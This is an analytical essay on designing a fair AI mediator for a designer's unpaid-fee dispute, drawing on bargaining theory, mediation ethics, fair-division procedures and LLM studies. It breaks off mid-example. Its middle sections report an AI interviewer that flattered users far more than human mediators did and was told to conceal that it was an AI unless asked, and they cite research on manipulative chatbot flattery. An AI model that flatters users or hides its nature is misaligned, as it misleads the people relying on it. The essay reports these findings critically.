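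Braithwaite preferred his own solution, which also respected the threat advantage. Suppes (1958) explains in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* that it builds on an arbitration scheme by Howard Raiffa. The arbitrator first imagines a contest in which each man tries only to get ahead of the other, and works out who would lead and by how much. The arbitrator then recommends the best outcome for both that preserves this lead. Measuring the lead requires a common unit of utility, which Braithwaite derived from the geometry of a parabola. Suppes admired the attempt but doubted that a geometrical argument would persuade two quarrelling neighbours to accept an arbitrator's advice.

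There is a reasonable case for arbitrating this way, because nobody has to decide whose music deserves more time, and Matthew has no reason to reject the result in favour of a noisy stalemate.

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later version of this objection, in which Rawls says that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Matthew gets more evenings because he happens not to mind noise, and the client pays less because it happens to have cash, but neither fact gives the other party a reason to accept the division as just.

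Rawls, though, was discussing the principles that govern a society's basic institutions, not individual contracts. Someone could accept his view and still let people bargain freely, provided everyone could afford to go to court. The objection applies to the designer's case because she can't afford to. Under an equal split of the surplus, she gets a lower price because of a defect in the legal system.

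David Gauthier also wanted to base morality on a bargain between rational people, but without letting them use threats. In the chapter of *Morals by agreement* on the initial bargaining position, Gauthier (1986) rejects both the threat point and the outcome of unrestrained conflict as baselines. He instead proposes a limit he calls the proviso, which rules out bettering oneself by worsening the situation of others. He argues that rational people would accept this limit, and that cooperation without it tends to be unstable because it depends on things like ideology and entrenched history.

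The proviso clearly excludes the client's threat of delay, whose only purpose is to make the designer worse off so that she will accept less. The proviso is harder to apply to the original $1,000 and $4,000. If her work met the brief, the client would gain at her expense by using it without paying. If it did not, the client may be entitled to withhold some of the fee. Applying the proviso therefore depends on the legal merits, which the two dispute.

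Binmore agrees with Gauthier that the starting position matters but finds these criteria ad hoc. He thinks a baseline should follow from the parties' circumstances, not from a theorist's choice. He also rejects Gauthier's suggestion that threats are idle because rational people never carry them out. The deal people reach depends on what would happen if they failed to agree, so a credible threat affects the deal even if nobody acts on it.

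Binmore judges fairness using a version of Rawls's original position, in which people bargain without knowing which role they will have, and each role is equally likely. A dispute platform could imitate this to some extent by asking its users to choose a standard before any dispute arises. This would work poorly for freelance work, because designers and clients mostly know which side they will be on.

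Binmore and Rawls disagree less than they seem to about what an AI mediator should do. Binmore explains that a mediator can't ignore power, because the client will refuse any payment above $6,000, whatever justice requires. Rawls explains why the mediator shouldn't call the result of that power fair. A mediator can accept both points by using the parties' fallbacks to work out which deals are possible, and a separate standard to choose among them.

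### Should a mediator answer for the outcome?

Two 1981 articles in the *Vermont Law Review* took up the practical side of this dispute. In *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, which dealt with conflicts over dams, power stations and water supplies, Susskind (1981) argued that mediators should accept responsibility for making agreements as fair and stable as possible. Sometimes a powerful party holds out for what it wants, and the others realise that they can take a small gain or get nothing. They all sign, but others learn from the agreement that this kind of pressure is acceptable, and weaker groups have less reason to negotiate next time.

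According to Susskind, a mediator should probably refuse a case if power is so unequal that a mutually acceptable agreement is unlikely, and withdraw if a party seeks terms that would be unjust to another party or to someone absent. The mediator may also have to strengthen a party's ability to negotiate. He admits that a mediator who intervenes in this way could lose the appearance of neutrality and the parties' trust.

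He could point out that mediators already influenced results. In the three cases he studied, they looked for items to trade, packaged issues and used the momentum of the talks to press holdouts. In one case, Congressman Wirth mediated a dispute over the Foothills water project near Denver. Local environmental groups joined only after the major parties had agreed on the basic points, and water users and ratepayers had no chance to choose representatives. If mediators affect the terms this much, the satisfaction of the people at the table is a weak test of a mediator's work.

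Susskind thought environmental disputes needed this broader responsibility partly because they affect so many absent people. The designer's dispute has only two parties, but Susskind's concern about precedent applies strongly to software, because a platform that uses one formula in thousands of disputes sets a going rate for unpaid freelancers, even if no one intends it to.

Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that Susskind's proposal would destroy what makes mediation work. People can safely tell a neutral mediator their priorities, the trade-offs they would accept and the disagreements within their own side, because the mediator keeps confidences and cannot insist on an outcome. Once a mediator has a preferred result, the parties must calculate what to reveal, as they do with an opponent. They also have to wonder whether the mediator is arranging the agenda,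 or even the meeting times, to get that result.

This is a serious problem for an AI mediator that needs to know both parties' fallbacks. The client may hide its fallback or refuse to take part if it believes the system favours poorer parties. The designer could then be left with her $1,000.

Stulberg also asks who authorised the mediator to decide what is right. He argues that a mediator can't know what absent people would have wanted, and would need an enormous amount of information about everyone affected to make sure the parties find the best possible deal. He compares the proposal to letting philosopher-kings take part in citizens' affairs. If mediation can't protect the public interest in some kind of dispute, he says, people should use another procedure. Three decades later, Stulberg (2012) argued that neutral mediation is an important form of justice because it advances people's dignity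 and freedom without violence.

However, this kind of neutrality does not remove power from the process. In Stulberg's account, a mediator should tell a party when its aim is out of reach in the negotiation, and make it reassess its own power if it disagrees. In his example, a mediator privately tells a union that the employer will hardly move on holidays, so the union should consider asking for something else. This advice uses the employer's power to put pressure on the union, even though the mediator doesn't say that the employer is right. An AI mediator would do the same if it told the designer she was unlikely to get more than $3,500.

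Stulberg accepts that there are limits. If an employer and a union agreed on a racially discriminatory hiring policy, the mediator should press them to consider the law, their own principles, their members' reactions and their long-term interests. If they persisted, the mediator could withdraw. Stulberg describes withdrawing as a decision the mediator makes as a moral agent, not as a mediator. Software doesn't have a separate private conscience, so its operator has to decide in advance which agreements it will refuse to assist, and that decision becomes part of the software's role as mediator.

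A system that only carries messages and calms people down can come fairly close to Stulberg's neutrality, but one that calculates a payment can't, because it has to start from some baseline. His question about authority then becomes the important one, and he suggests an answer by conceding that a mediator may announce a standard at the start and apply it if the parties choose to go ahead. He would still want the mediator's duties spelled out and would prefer another name for the service. Susskind suggested that mediators could be required to disclose their views on matters such as protecting underrepresented groups. Both positions are therefore compatible with a mediator that applies a standard of fairness, as long as the parties know what it is.

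### Four standards for the designer's dispute

The simplest standard is to measure each party's gain against its actual fallback and split the surplus equally, which pays the designer $3,500. Both sides have a reason to accept, and the mediator doesn't have to judge the quality of her work. But the client gets half of the $5,000 surplus, even though $4,000 of it comes from legal costs the designer would save. An equal split also rewards the client for any credible threat that raises her costs.

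A mediator can instead start from the legal merits. She has an even chance of winning, so the client pays her $5,000, the value of her claim before costs. Each side then keeps what it saves by avoiding court. As long as both sides agree on her chances, they should always accept such a payment, because neither does worse than in a lawsuit. This approach also removes the reward for delay, because delay makes a lawsuit more expensive but doesn't change what she is owed.

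This standard does not always favour the weaker party. If she has the funded lawyer and a 60% chance of winning, she gets $6,000 on the merits, $1,000 less than under the equal split. The main difficulty is estimating the chances. A wrong or biased estimate will shift money between the parties while the mediator appears to be applying the law neutrally. And if the designer is morally certain that she deserves the full $10,000, a mediator can't get it for her while the client's limit is $6,000. She would need a court, or some other body with power over the client.

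The third option is a floor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers have refined the Nash solution so that everyone's payoff meets a minimum. Suppose the designer worked 100 hours and the floor is $40 an hour, or $4,000. If the floor acts only as a limit, it raises her payment from $3,500 to $4,000. If it replaces her fallback as the baseline, the parties split the remaining $2,000 surplus equally and she gets $5,000. The operator has to specify which rule applies. A floor can prevent the worst bargains without requiring a full theory of justice, but a floor of $6,500 would prevent any deal and leave her with $1,000.

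Finally, the mediator can keep the actual fallbacks and give the weaker party a larger share of the surplus. A 70% share would pay the designer $4,500, and even a 100% share would pay her only $6,000. The Nash formula allows this because each party's gain can carry a weight. In Binmore's account, though, the weights reflect patience, so the party in a hurry gets less. Giving the weaker party more weight is a moral decision that has to be justified from outside bargaining theory. It also requires the mediator to decide who is weaker and by how much, which gives both sides a reason to look poor.

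For a dispute like this one, the legal merits seem the best starting point if the mediator can estimate them reliably. The mediator would then use the fallbacks only to check that both sides could accept the result. If the estimate is too uncertain, an equal split of the surplus is easier to defend than an invented weight, and a modest floor can limit the harm. The choice may differ where the law itself is unfair to one side.

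Whichever standard the operator chooses, the mediator should explain it before asking for private information. Otherwise, the designer may assume that a $3,500 proposal estimates what her work was worth, when it only divides the savings from avoiding court. If the system uses her need for money to calculate her share, she has to know that before she mentions the rent. The client is entitled to the same explanation, since it may be willing to split the savings but not to accept a machine's interpretation of the contract.

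The explanation can be short: "This figure divides what you would both save by settling. It is not an estimate of what a court would award." The mediator should also give the figure under the other standards it can apply, if that would not expose confidential answers. A designer who sees $3,500 beside a merits estimate of $5,000 knows she is being asked to give up $1,500 because suing is expensive for her. She can then decide whether to accept that or look for help with the costs.

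## Learning what each side wants without exposing the weaker side

To apply any of these standards well, a mediator must learn things the parties would not tell each other, such as the designer's need for cash by Friday. Yang and Nyarko (2026) explain in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that people withhold such information because both sides share the gains from disclosure, but only the person who discloses risks being exploited.

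The risk is greater for someone with a poor fallback. Suppose the client will make one final offer and thinks there is a 50% chance that the designer has a free lawyer. Her fallback is worth $3,000 with a lawyer and $1,000 without one. If the client offers $3,000, she accepts either way and the client keeps $7,000. If it offers $1,000, she accepts only if she has no lawyer. The client then gets $9,000 if she accepts and $4,000 if she refuses, an average of $6,500, so it offers $3,000. If it learns that she has no lawyer, it offers $1,000 and she loses $2,000, whereas a designer with a lawyer loses nothing by saying so.

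### A private interview, step by step

The mediator should interview each party separately. It should begin each interview by saying who can read the answers, which standard of fairness it will apply, and that it is a machine.

The mediator first asks about interests, the reasons behind a demand. It could ask the designer what she needs the money for and what else she wants from the client. She might say that her rent is due and that she wants to show the work in her portfolio. Giving her permission to show it may cost the client nothing, but the idea might not come up in an argument about price.

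The mediator next needs to learn each side's priorities. Few people can say what a payment date is worth to them, but most can choose between two offers. If the designer would take $3,250 on Friday over $3,500 in a month, but would wait for the $3,500 rather than take $3,150 on Friday, early payment is worth between $250 and $350 to her. The mediator can record the midpoint, $300.

Asking about a party's fallback needs more care. If the mediator asks "What is the least you would take?", a worried person may answer with what she thinks she can get. It is better to ask about her chance of winning, the cost of suing and how long a case would take. She can then see which of these estimates to check and whether a cheaper court would change what her fallback is worth.

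For each item, the mediator should then ask whether it may tell the client, may use the information only in its own calculations, or must ignore it. Its proposals can also reveal secrets. If it suggests early payment only when someone is short of cash, the suggestion reveals the shortage. It should therefore ask about payment dates in every dispute and routinely offer packages with different dates. It should not reveal that a party has refused permission to share something, since the refusal is a clue.

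Finally, the mediator reads back what it has recorded. The designer's record might look like this:

| Subject | Record | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The client approved the work in a message on 3 May | Show the message to the client |
| Interests | She wants the work in her portfolio | Tell the client |
| Priorities | Payment by Friday is worth about $300 to her | Use in calculations only |
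| Fallback | $1,000: an even chance of $10,000, less $4,000 in costs | Use only to check that she could accept a proposal |

She should be able to correct any line and see the record again before the mediator makes a proposal, because people's priorities change as they negotiate.

Technical safeguards can protect the mediator's copy of this record, but not a copy that a party pastes into another service. Kim warns in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* that parties who put settlement proposals into unvetted AI tools may let outside companies retain them and accidentally waive legal privilege. The mediator should mention these risks before the interview, because someone without a lawyer may well ask a chatbot for advice.

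### An automated interviewer

In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus built and tested an AI interviewer with four modules, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One predicts the interviewee's priorities, emotional state and willingness to cooperate. Another conducts the conversation in eight phases, which include exploring preferences, setting priorities and considering the other side's view. A third, the critic, reviews each message before the interviewee sees it and can reject it for faults such as asking two questions at once. The last writes a report for a human mediator.

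In the first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty spoke to the AI and 18 to a professional human mediator, for eight to ten minutes. On a five-point scale, average trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the humans. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone also rose in both groups. The AI predicted the students' preferences with 36% less error than the human mediators did.

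The AI was also too agreeable. It affirmed what the student said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Students who spoke to the AI came to rate the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who spoke to a human came to rate them as less important. If an interviewer like this encouraged the designer to believe she was certain to win $10,000, she might reject a payment of $5,000 and go to court with a claim worth $1,000 after costs.

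Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to validate less, to challenge vague answers, and to ask people how likely they were to get what they hoped for and what their backup plan was. They also made the critic stricter. With a new group of 22 students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. The new instructions probably caused most of this drop, but the researchers did not randomly assign students to the old and new versions. The rise in trust was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The researchers made these changes because the first group had become more attached to the disputed issues, but the paper does not report whether the second group did too.

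These results show that a short automated interview can make people feel better prepared, at least immediately afterwards, but not that it leads to better agreements, because the students never negotiated. The designer could leave such an interview calm, confident and trusting, and still accept $1,200. The scenario also gave no roommate an obvious advantage in power. To test whether an interviewer protects the weaker side, researchers would need to give people unequal fallbacks, let them bargain for real money, and check what the stronger side learned.

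The AI was instructed not to mention being an AI when it introduced itself, though it had to admit it if asked. That instruction would be wrong for a real dispute, because people should know they are talking to an AI, without having to ask, before they decide whether to reveal their fallback.

### How an interview can weaken a claim

A party can weaken their position during the mediator's interview, before anyone makes an offer. For example, someone used to being underpaid may start by asking for less than she is owed. The mediator should therefore ask what her contract entitles her to before asking what she would accept, and avoid suggesting a figure of its own.

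A language model's suggestions can depend on the user's apparent identity. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models for advice on job negotiations, changing only the candidate's name and pronouns. All four recommended lower salary targets for women. The average gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When ranking 25 negotiable terms, the models also placed remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation assistance higher for men.

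The study tested advice to one side, so it cannot show how large the effect would be in a mediation interview. But an interviewer that suggests priorities could have the same effect. If it asks a female designer about flexible deadlines and a male designer about late-payment interest, its records of their priorities will differ even if they want the same things. The interviewer should start with open questions, then use the same checklist for everyone.

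Language can also put a party at a disadvantage. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 models English writing requests, most of them translated from Chinese, at different levels of fluency. The models tended to reproduce a request's weak organisation, thin content and limited vocabulary in their answers, but not its spelling and grammar mistakes. For each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, response quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five.

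Those effects are small, and the study covered only the first reply to a writing task, whereas in an interview the model can ask follow-up questions. A short, badly organised account could still lead the model to summarise a strong claim poorly, and the party might not know enough English to notice. Each party should be able to answer questions and check the record in the language they know best.

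People who write little present a similar problem in any language. Bergen and Kraus had their critic track whether the conversation had covered all three issues and reject any attempt to finish before it had. A mediator could use the same check to make sure both parties' records are equally complete. If the client's lawyer has supplied six pages and the designer two sentences, the mediator should keep asking the designer questions.

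Some people have the opposite problem and say too much. Yang and Nyarko cite research in which people were less afraid of being judged by a machine than by a human, although studies disagree about whether this makes them disclose more. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, some participants saw flattery as harmless politeness and an intimate question as an attempt to make the chat feel more real. A party who sees a chatbot this way might accept a suggested priority to be agreeable, or reveal a debt unrelated to the dispute. The interviewer should explain why it needs each sensitive answer and make questions easy to skip.

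### Why tell the mediator the truth?

A good interview can help people say what they want, but it doesn't give them a reason to be honest. Suppose the client thinks that only one designer in four has the free lawyer. It offers $1,000, because that leaves it with $7,750 on average, while offering $3,000 would leave it with $7,000. A designer who has the lawyer refuses and sues, even though both sides would have preferred a deal at $3,500.

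A mediator couldn't solve this by privately asking the designer whether she has a lawyer and telling the client her answer. If the client believed the answer, a designer without a lawyer could gain $2,000 by claiming to have one. The client would realise this, ignore the message and offer $1,000 again. If the mediator kept her answer secret and never used it, she would have no reason to lie, but her answer would have no effect on the offer.

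Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, prove a general version of this argument for international disputes. They assume that each side is uncertain only about the other's cost of fighting, that either can refuse a settlement and fight, and that the mediator knows only what the parties tell it. Under these conditions, rational parties can reach exactly the same outcomes with a mediator as by talking directly. This holds whether the mediator is biased or neutral, and however many private meetings it arranges.

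In the proof, the parties do the mediator's work themselves. Each announces its private cost and a random number. The two numbers together act as a fair lottery that selects one of the outcomes the mediator might have recommended. If either side departs from the selected outcome, both reject the deal.

The theorem does not apply to a mediator with its own source of information. In the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates brought intelligence and the results of war games, which helped persuade both sides that war would not benefit them. An AI mediator can similarly check the contract, the messages and the court's fees. But it has to be careful about what it checks, because if it offered to confirm to the client that a designer has a lawyer, any designer without that confirmation would look weak.

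The result also depends on what the parties are hiding. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies disputes in which each side hides its strength, which affects what both would get from a fight. A confidential mediator can help by sometimes recommending an equal split between a strong party and a weak one. The strong party can't tell from this whether its opponent is weak, so it accepts. Weak parties then have less to fear from admitting they are weak. The mediator must also sometimes walk away when both claim to be strong, or weak parties would always bluff.

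The designer's dispute involves both kinds of secret. Her rent and legal costs matter mainly to her, as in Fey and Ramsay's model. A message in which the client approved the work would change what both sides could expect in court, as in the model of Hörner and colleagues.

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the more hopeful theory with a computer as mediator. Pairs of players divided 100 points, which shrank to 70 if they failed to agree. When half of the players were strong, 57% of weak players admitted their weakness to the computer, compared with 31% who admitted it directly to an opponent. When a third were strong, the figures were 64% and 30%. But players agreed no more often with the mediator than without it. The theory works only if players are almost perfectly honest, because once some weak players bluff, a strong player offered an equal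 split may do better by rejecting it.

So confidentiality can make people more honest without producing more settlements. The mediator's threat to walk away would also be hard to justify in the designer's case, since carrying it out would leave her with $1,000.

Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) argue in *Shuttle Diplomacy* that private meetings also help because people may not know at the start what a settlement is worth to them. In their model, the mediator sets a price and then helps each side discover its own value in small private steps. Because the parties learn so little at each step, they have less opportunity to misreport. The process always finds the efficient outcome, but it guarantees a fair split only if the range of likely values is the same for both sides, which will often not be true of unequal parties.

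If the mediator can't give people a reason to be honest about their fallbacks, it can propose terms that don't depend on them. Under the legal-merits standard, it could use the documents to calculate a $5,000 payment and ask each side privately whether it accepts. Unlike a formula that divides the surplus, this approach wouldn't require the designer to reveal her $1,000 fallback or let the client gain by exaggerating its own.

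### Settling first and disclosing afterwards

Another way to make disclosure safer is to postpone it. Raiffa (1985), in *Post-settlement settlements*, proposed an extra step after the parties reach a deal. Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, describes a simple form in which they pause before carrying out the deal and ask each other whether they can improve it. In the mediated form, they tell a neutral third party about their interests, and that person suggests a new agreement, which replaces the first only if both accept.

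Suppose the designer and the client have agreed on $2,500, payable in a month, and the designer then tells the mediator about the rent. As before, payment by Friday would add $250 of value, and selling the client the editable design files would add another $500. If the client pays $2,675 on Friday and receives the files, each side is $375 better off than under the first deal.

Before the first deal, the client could have used her rent to push the price down. Now she can reject any change and keep the $2,500. Yang and Nyarko describe an experiment by Onderstal and Yang that supports this reasoning. Suppliers bidding for a contract knew which location the buyer preferred, but recommending it before the auction could intensify competition and lower the price. 42% of bidders recommended it beforehand, while 94% of winning suppliers did so afterwards.

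Disclosure after a deal still carries some risk. The client could demand most of the $750, knowing that she would accept any improvement. If she can't afford to enforce the first deal, the client could also threaten not to pay and offer her $2,000 on Friday instead. The money should therefore be in escrow before she says anything about the rent. A client that expects to hire her again may also remember what it learned and use it in the next negotiation.

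Yang and Nyarko report results from two early software systems, which produced few improved deals. Rangaswamy and Shell (1997) asked negotiators to score the possible terms, then used the scores to suggest Pareto improvements, changes that help at least one side without hurting the other. Fourteen pairs reached this stage with a deal that could be improved. Six reopened their deal, and three improved it. Gettinger and colleagues (2016) studied Inspire, a web-based negotiation system, in which 163 pairs had deals that could have been better for both sides. Only 52 of those pairs entered the post-settlement stage, and 21 improved their deal.

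The design of the software may explain much of this. Both systems relied on preferences that people had stated before negotiating. Rangaswamy and Shell's participants said their preferences had since changed, and Inspire did not let people revise them. Negotiators also had to reopen talks with each other, which some found uncomfortable. On Inspire, success depended partly on the pair's gender mix and on differences in their language proficiency, so the procedure may have worked least well for some of the people who most needed help. A language model can interview people again after the deal and draft new terms, and most pairs in Yang and Nyarko's experiment accepted those terms.

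Even when the extra step works perfectly, it preserves the inequality of the first deal. In the example, the designer ends up with the equivalent of $2,875. If the parties had split the whole surplus equally, including the new $750, she would have had $3,875. The $1,000 difference is what she lost by agreeing to $2,500 instead of $3,500. Either side can veto a change, and the client would veto one that gave the $1,000 back. To reach a fair outcome, a mediator has to apply its standard of fairness to the first deal. It can then leave questions about the rent until the price is settled.

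## Turning preferences into a proposed settlement

After the interviews, the mediator has a private record of what each side wants and must turn the two records into one proposal. A solver can apply a fixed rule and prove that its answer follows from the numbers. A language model can also write a proposal directly, but that proposal may sound just as reasonable without following any rule. In either case, a party that knows the other side's priorities may be able to gain by misreporting its own.

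### Adjusted Winner

Suppose the designer and the client also disagree about who owns the rights to the design and whether the client has to credit her publicly. They could use Adjusted Winner, a procedure that the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor designed for two parties dividing several items. Each party secretly spreads 100 points over the items, giving more to those it wants more.

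| Item | Designer's points | Client's points | Her points divided by the client's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $10,000 fee | 50 | 40 | 1.25 |
| Design rights | 20 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Public credit | 30 | 10 | 3 |

The procedure first gives each item to whoever put more points on it. The designer gets the fee and the credit, worth 80 points to her, and the client gets the rights, worth 50 points to it.

The designer is ahead, so the procedure moves items or parts of items from her to the client until their scores match. It starts with the fee, which has the lowest ratio in the last column among her items. If a fraction t of the fee moves, she has 80 − 50t points and the client has 50 + 40t. These are equal when t is one third. She therefore receives $6,667 and public credit, the client keeps $3,333 and gets the rights, and each side ends with 63.3 points.

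The ratio shows how many points the designer loses for each point the client gains. She loses 1.25 when part of the fee moves to the client and three when part of the credit does. If the procedure had moved the credit first, the client would have received three-quarters of it, and each side would have ended with only 57.5 points.

The result is equitable, because both parties value their own shares equally. It is also envy-free, because each side thinks the other's share is worth only 36.7 points and so wouldn't swap. No other division would make one side better off without hurting the other. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) explains this last property by lining up the items by ratio, which here gives the order credit, fee, rights. If the designer takes everything to the left of some boundary and the client takes everything to the right, no trade can help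 both. Adjusted Winner puts the boundary where the scores match, so it splits at most one item. Aziz and colleagues prove that it is the only procedure that always produces an equitable result, leaves no mutual gains unused and splits at most one item.

These guarantees depend on the assumptions that a third of the fee is worth a third of its points, and that the value of one item doesn't depend on who gets another. Public credit might be worth more to the designer if the client uses the design widely, which would break the second assumption. It also helps that the item being split was the fee, because it's unclear how to divide a public credit.

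Points also don't show how badly off a party is, only what it wants most. Suppose the designer needs money for rent, so she gives 70 points to the fee, 10 to the rights and 20 to the credit. The procedure then pays her $6,364, about $300 less than before, because each dollar now brings her more points and she needs fewer dollars to match the client's score. The Nash solution penalizes need in a similar way, but more heavily.

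Adjusted Winner doesn't account for what happens if talks fail. This keeps the designer's weak fallback from reducing her share, but the client can still refuse the result. If the client already has the files and expects to keep both the rights and $4,000 without a deal, its fallback is worth 66 points, so it would refuse a package worth 63.3. To get its agreement, the mediator would have to leave it at least 40% of the fee, so the designer could receive no more than $6,000 along with the credit. The mediator should therefore compare every proposal with both parties' fallbacks before showing it to either of them.

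### When the parties' claims are unequal

Equal treatment is not always right. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) gives the example of an inheritance in which close relatives are entitled to more than distant ones. A distant cousin might envy a daughter's larger share but have no reason to complain.

The usual solution is to require a weighted envy-free division, in which each party's value for its own share, divided by its own entitlement, is at least its value for the other's share divided by the other's entitlement. If the contract entitled the designer to 60% of the value in dispute and the client to 40%, a weighted form of Adjusted Winner would move the boundary until her score was one and a half times the client's. She would receive $9,545 and the credit, worth 77.7 points to her, and the client's share would be worth 51.8 points to the client.

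If the percentages were reversed, she would receive only $3,913. Because the weights affect the result this much, they should come from something both sides can inspect, such as a contract or a statute. A mediator that gave the client more weight because it was larger or could hold out longer would be adding the client's bargaining power to the formula.

Items that can't be split cause a further problem, because if both parties want the same item more than everything else combined, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other. Researchers therefore use a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one item, which allows envy as long as removing one item from the other party's share would end it. This standard has weighted versions, but *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited* (2021) finds problems with the earlier ones and proposes others. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair Division via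 Subsidies* (2026) proves that two parties with unequal entitlements can always divide whole items, including burdensome ones, so that the result is close to weighted envy-free and payments can make it fully so.

### How the client gains from knowing her points

Suppose the client knows the designer will report 50, 20 and 30. The client then reports 49 for the fee, 26 for the rights and 25 for the credit, instead of its true values of 40, 50 and 10.

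Each item initially goes to the same party as before. But the client now appears to have only 26 points against her 80, so the procedure has to move more of the fee. The scores are equal when 80 − 50t = 26 + 49t, so t is about 0.545 and the client keeps $5,455 of the fee instead of $3,333.

| | Honest reports | Client misreports |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the designer | $6,667 | $4,545 |
| Designer's score | 63.3 | 52.7 |
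| Client's score on its own report | 63.3 | 52.7 |
| Client's true score | 63.3 | 71.8 |

The client gains by understating how much it cares about the rights. The designer put 20 points on them, so the client needs only 21 to win them, and bidding more would make it look better off than necessary. It uses the spare points to claim that it cares about the fee and the credit almost as much as she does, so it seems to deserve compensation for losing them. The procedure then gives both sides a score of 52.7, and the designer cannot tell that the client misstated its preferences.

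An honest party has some protection. Whatever the client reports, the procedure is envy-free according to the points the designer entered, so she always gets at least 50. The client can get at most 74 while she gets 50, and Aziz and colleagues show that it can get as close to 74 as it likes by almost copying her points. A mediator might find a near-copy suspicious, but it could also come from two people who honestly want the same things.

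The gain comes from knowing the other side's points, not from being wealthier. If the designer knew the client's points and the client reported honestly, she could push her own score towards 80 and leave the client with 50. Lying without that knowledge is risky. Suppose the client reports 49, 26 and 25, but the designer has put 30 points on the fee, 40 on the rights and 30 on the credit. She then gets the rights, and the client ends with a true score of 43.8 instead of the 56.7 it would have got by reporting honestly.

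If each side knows what the other wants, both can misreport their own preferences. Aziz and colleagues show that, under the usual ways of breaking ties, every pair of reports may leave at least one side able to gain by changing its report. But there is always a pair at which neither could gain more than a tiny amount. In their proof, one party reports honestly and the other almost copies that report. The mathematics does not determine which party copies, but a repeat player has more chance to learn how.

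The mediator should therefore collect both reports before showing either side a proposal, and should not let anyone try out different reports. The client knows its own points and its share of the fee, so it can use even a single proposal to write an equation that her points must satisfy. If it could change its report slightly and run the procedure again, it would have a second equation, and in this example the two are enough to calculate all her points.

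People may also have negotiating agents report their preferences for them. These agents can calculate a profitable lie in seconds, but it is less clear whether they will tell it. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) found that AI agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did under two comparable procedures for matching applicants with places. Those agents were not trying to exploit a known opponent, so a mediator can take only limited reassurance from the result.

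### What no bargaining rule can do

A different rule would not remove the problem entirely. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rule for trade between a buyer and a seller can combine four properties, which *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2025) lists. The first is that honest reporting is each side's best policy, at least if it expects the other to be honest. The second is that the trade happens whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The third is that neither side expects to lose by taking part, and the fourth is that whoever runs the process never has to add money.

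The editable design files show why these properties conflict. Suppose the designer's cost of preparing them and their value to the client are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $600, and each side knows only its own figure. If the two sides traded whenever the files were worth more than they cost, their average combined gain would be $100, counting cases with no trade as zero.

One way to get both sides to report honestly is to charge the client the designer's stated cost and pay the designer the client's stated value. Neither can then improve its own price by lying, since its report affects only whether the trade happens. But if the designer's cost is $200 and the client's value is $500, the client pays $200, the designer receives $500, and the mediator has to supply the other $300. On average, the mediator would have to add $100 per dispute, which equals the average gain from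 trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rule can keep the other three properties without outside money. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) describes this as someone having to step in and cover some of the losses.

The theorem requires the two values to be private and independent, so that learning one reveals nothing about the other. The version in *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* (2025) also requires that each value can fall anywhere within a continuous range and that the two ranges overlap. If everyone knew that the designer would accept $3,000 for her work and that the client would pay at least $4,000, the mediator could propose $3,500. Neither side could change the figure by lying, and both would accept. The theorem applies when nobody can be sure that a deal is worth making. It doesn't directly cover evidence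 about the contract, which affects what both sides could expect in court.

Even where the theorem applies, the loss may be modest. For the design files, a fixed price of $300 that either side can refuse gives nobody a reason to lie. It yields an average gain of $75 because it prevents some worthwhile trades, such as when the files cost $350 and are worth $500. The best rule without outside money yields about $84 by allowing a trade only when the files are worth at least $150 more than they cost. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best such rule yields at least half of the ideal gain on average, whatever the ranges of independent values, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

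Because that guarantee covers only the total gain, a rule could meet it while giving the client most of that gain. In the fee dispute, a payment based on the legal merits works like a fixed price, so it will also miss some deals that a perfectly informed mediator could find.

### Asking a language model to divide fairly

A mediator built on a language model could ask the model for a fair division instead of using formulas. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on ten small problems based on a 2007 study, in which Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe asked people to make the same choices. Each problem states how much a few people value each of three to six items, and some problems also include money. Each model answered every problem 100 times, and the researchers compared its answers with the human ones.

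One problem has three people, three items and five units of money, which are worth the same to everyone.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

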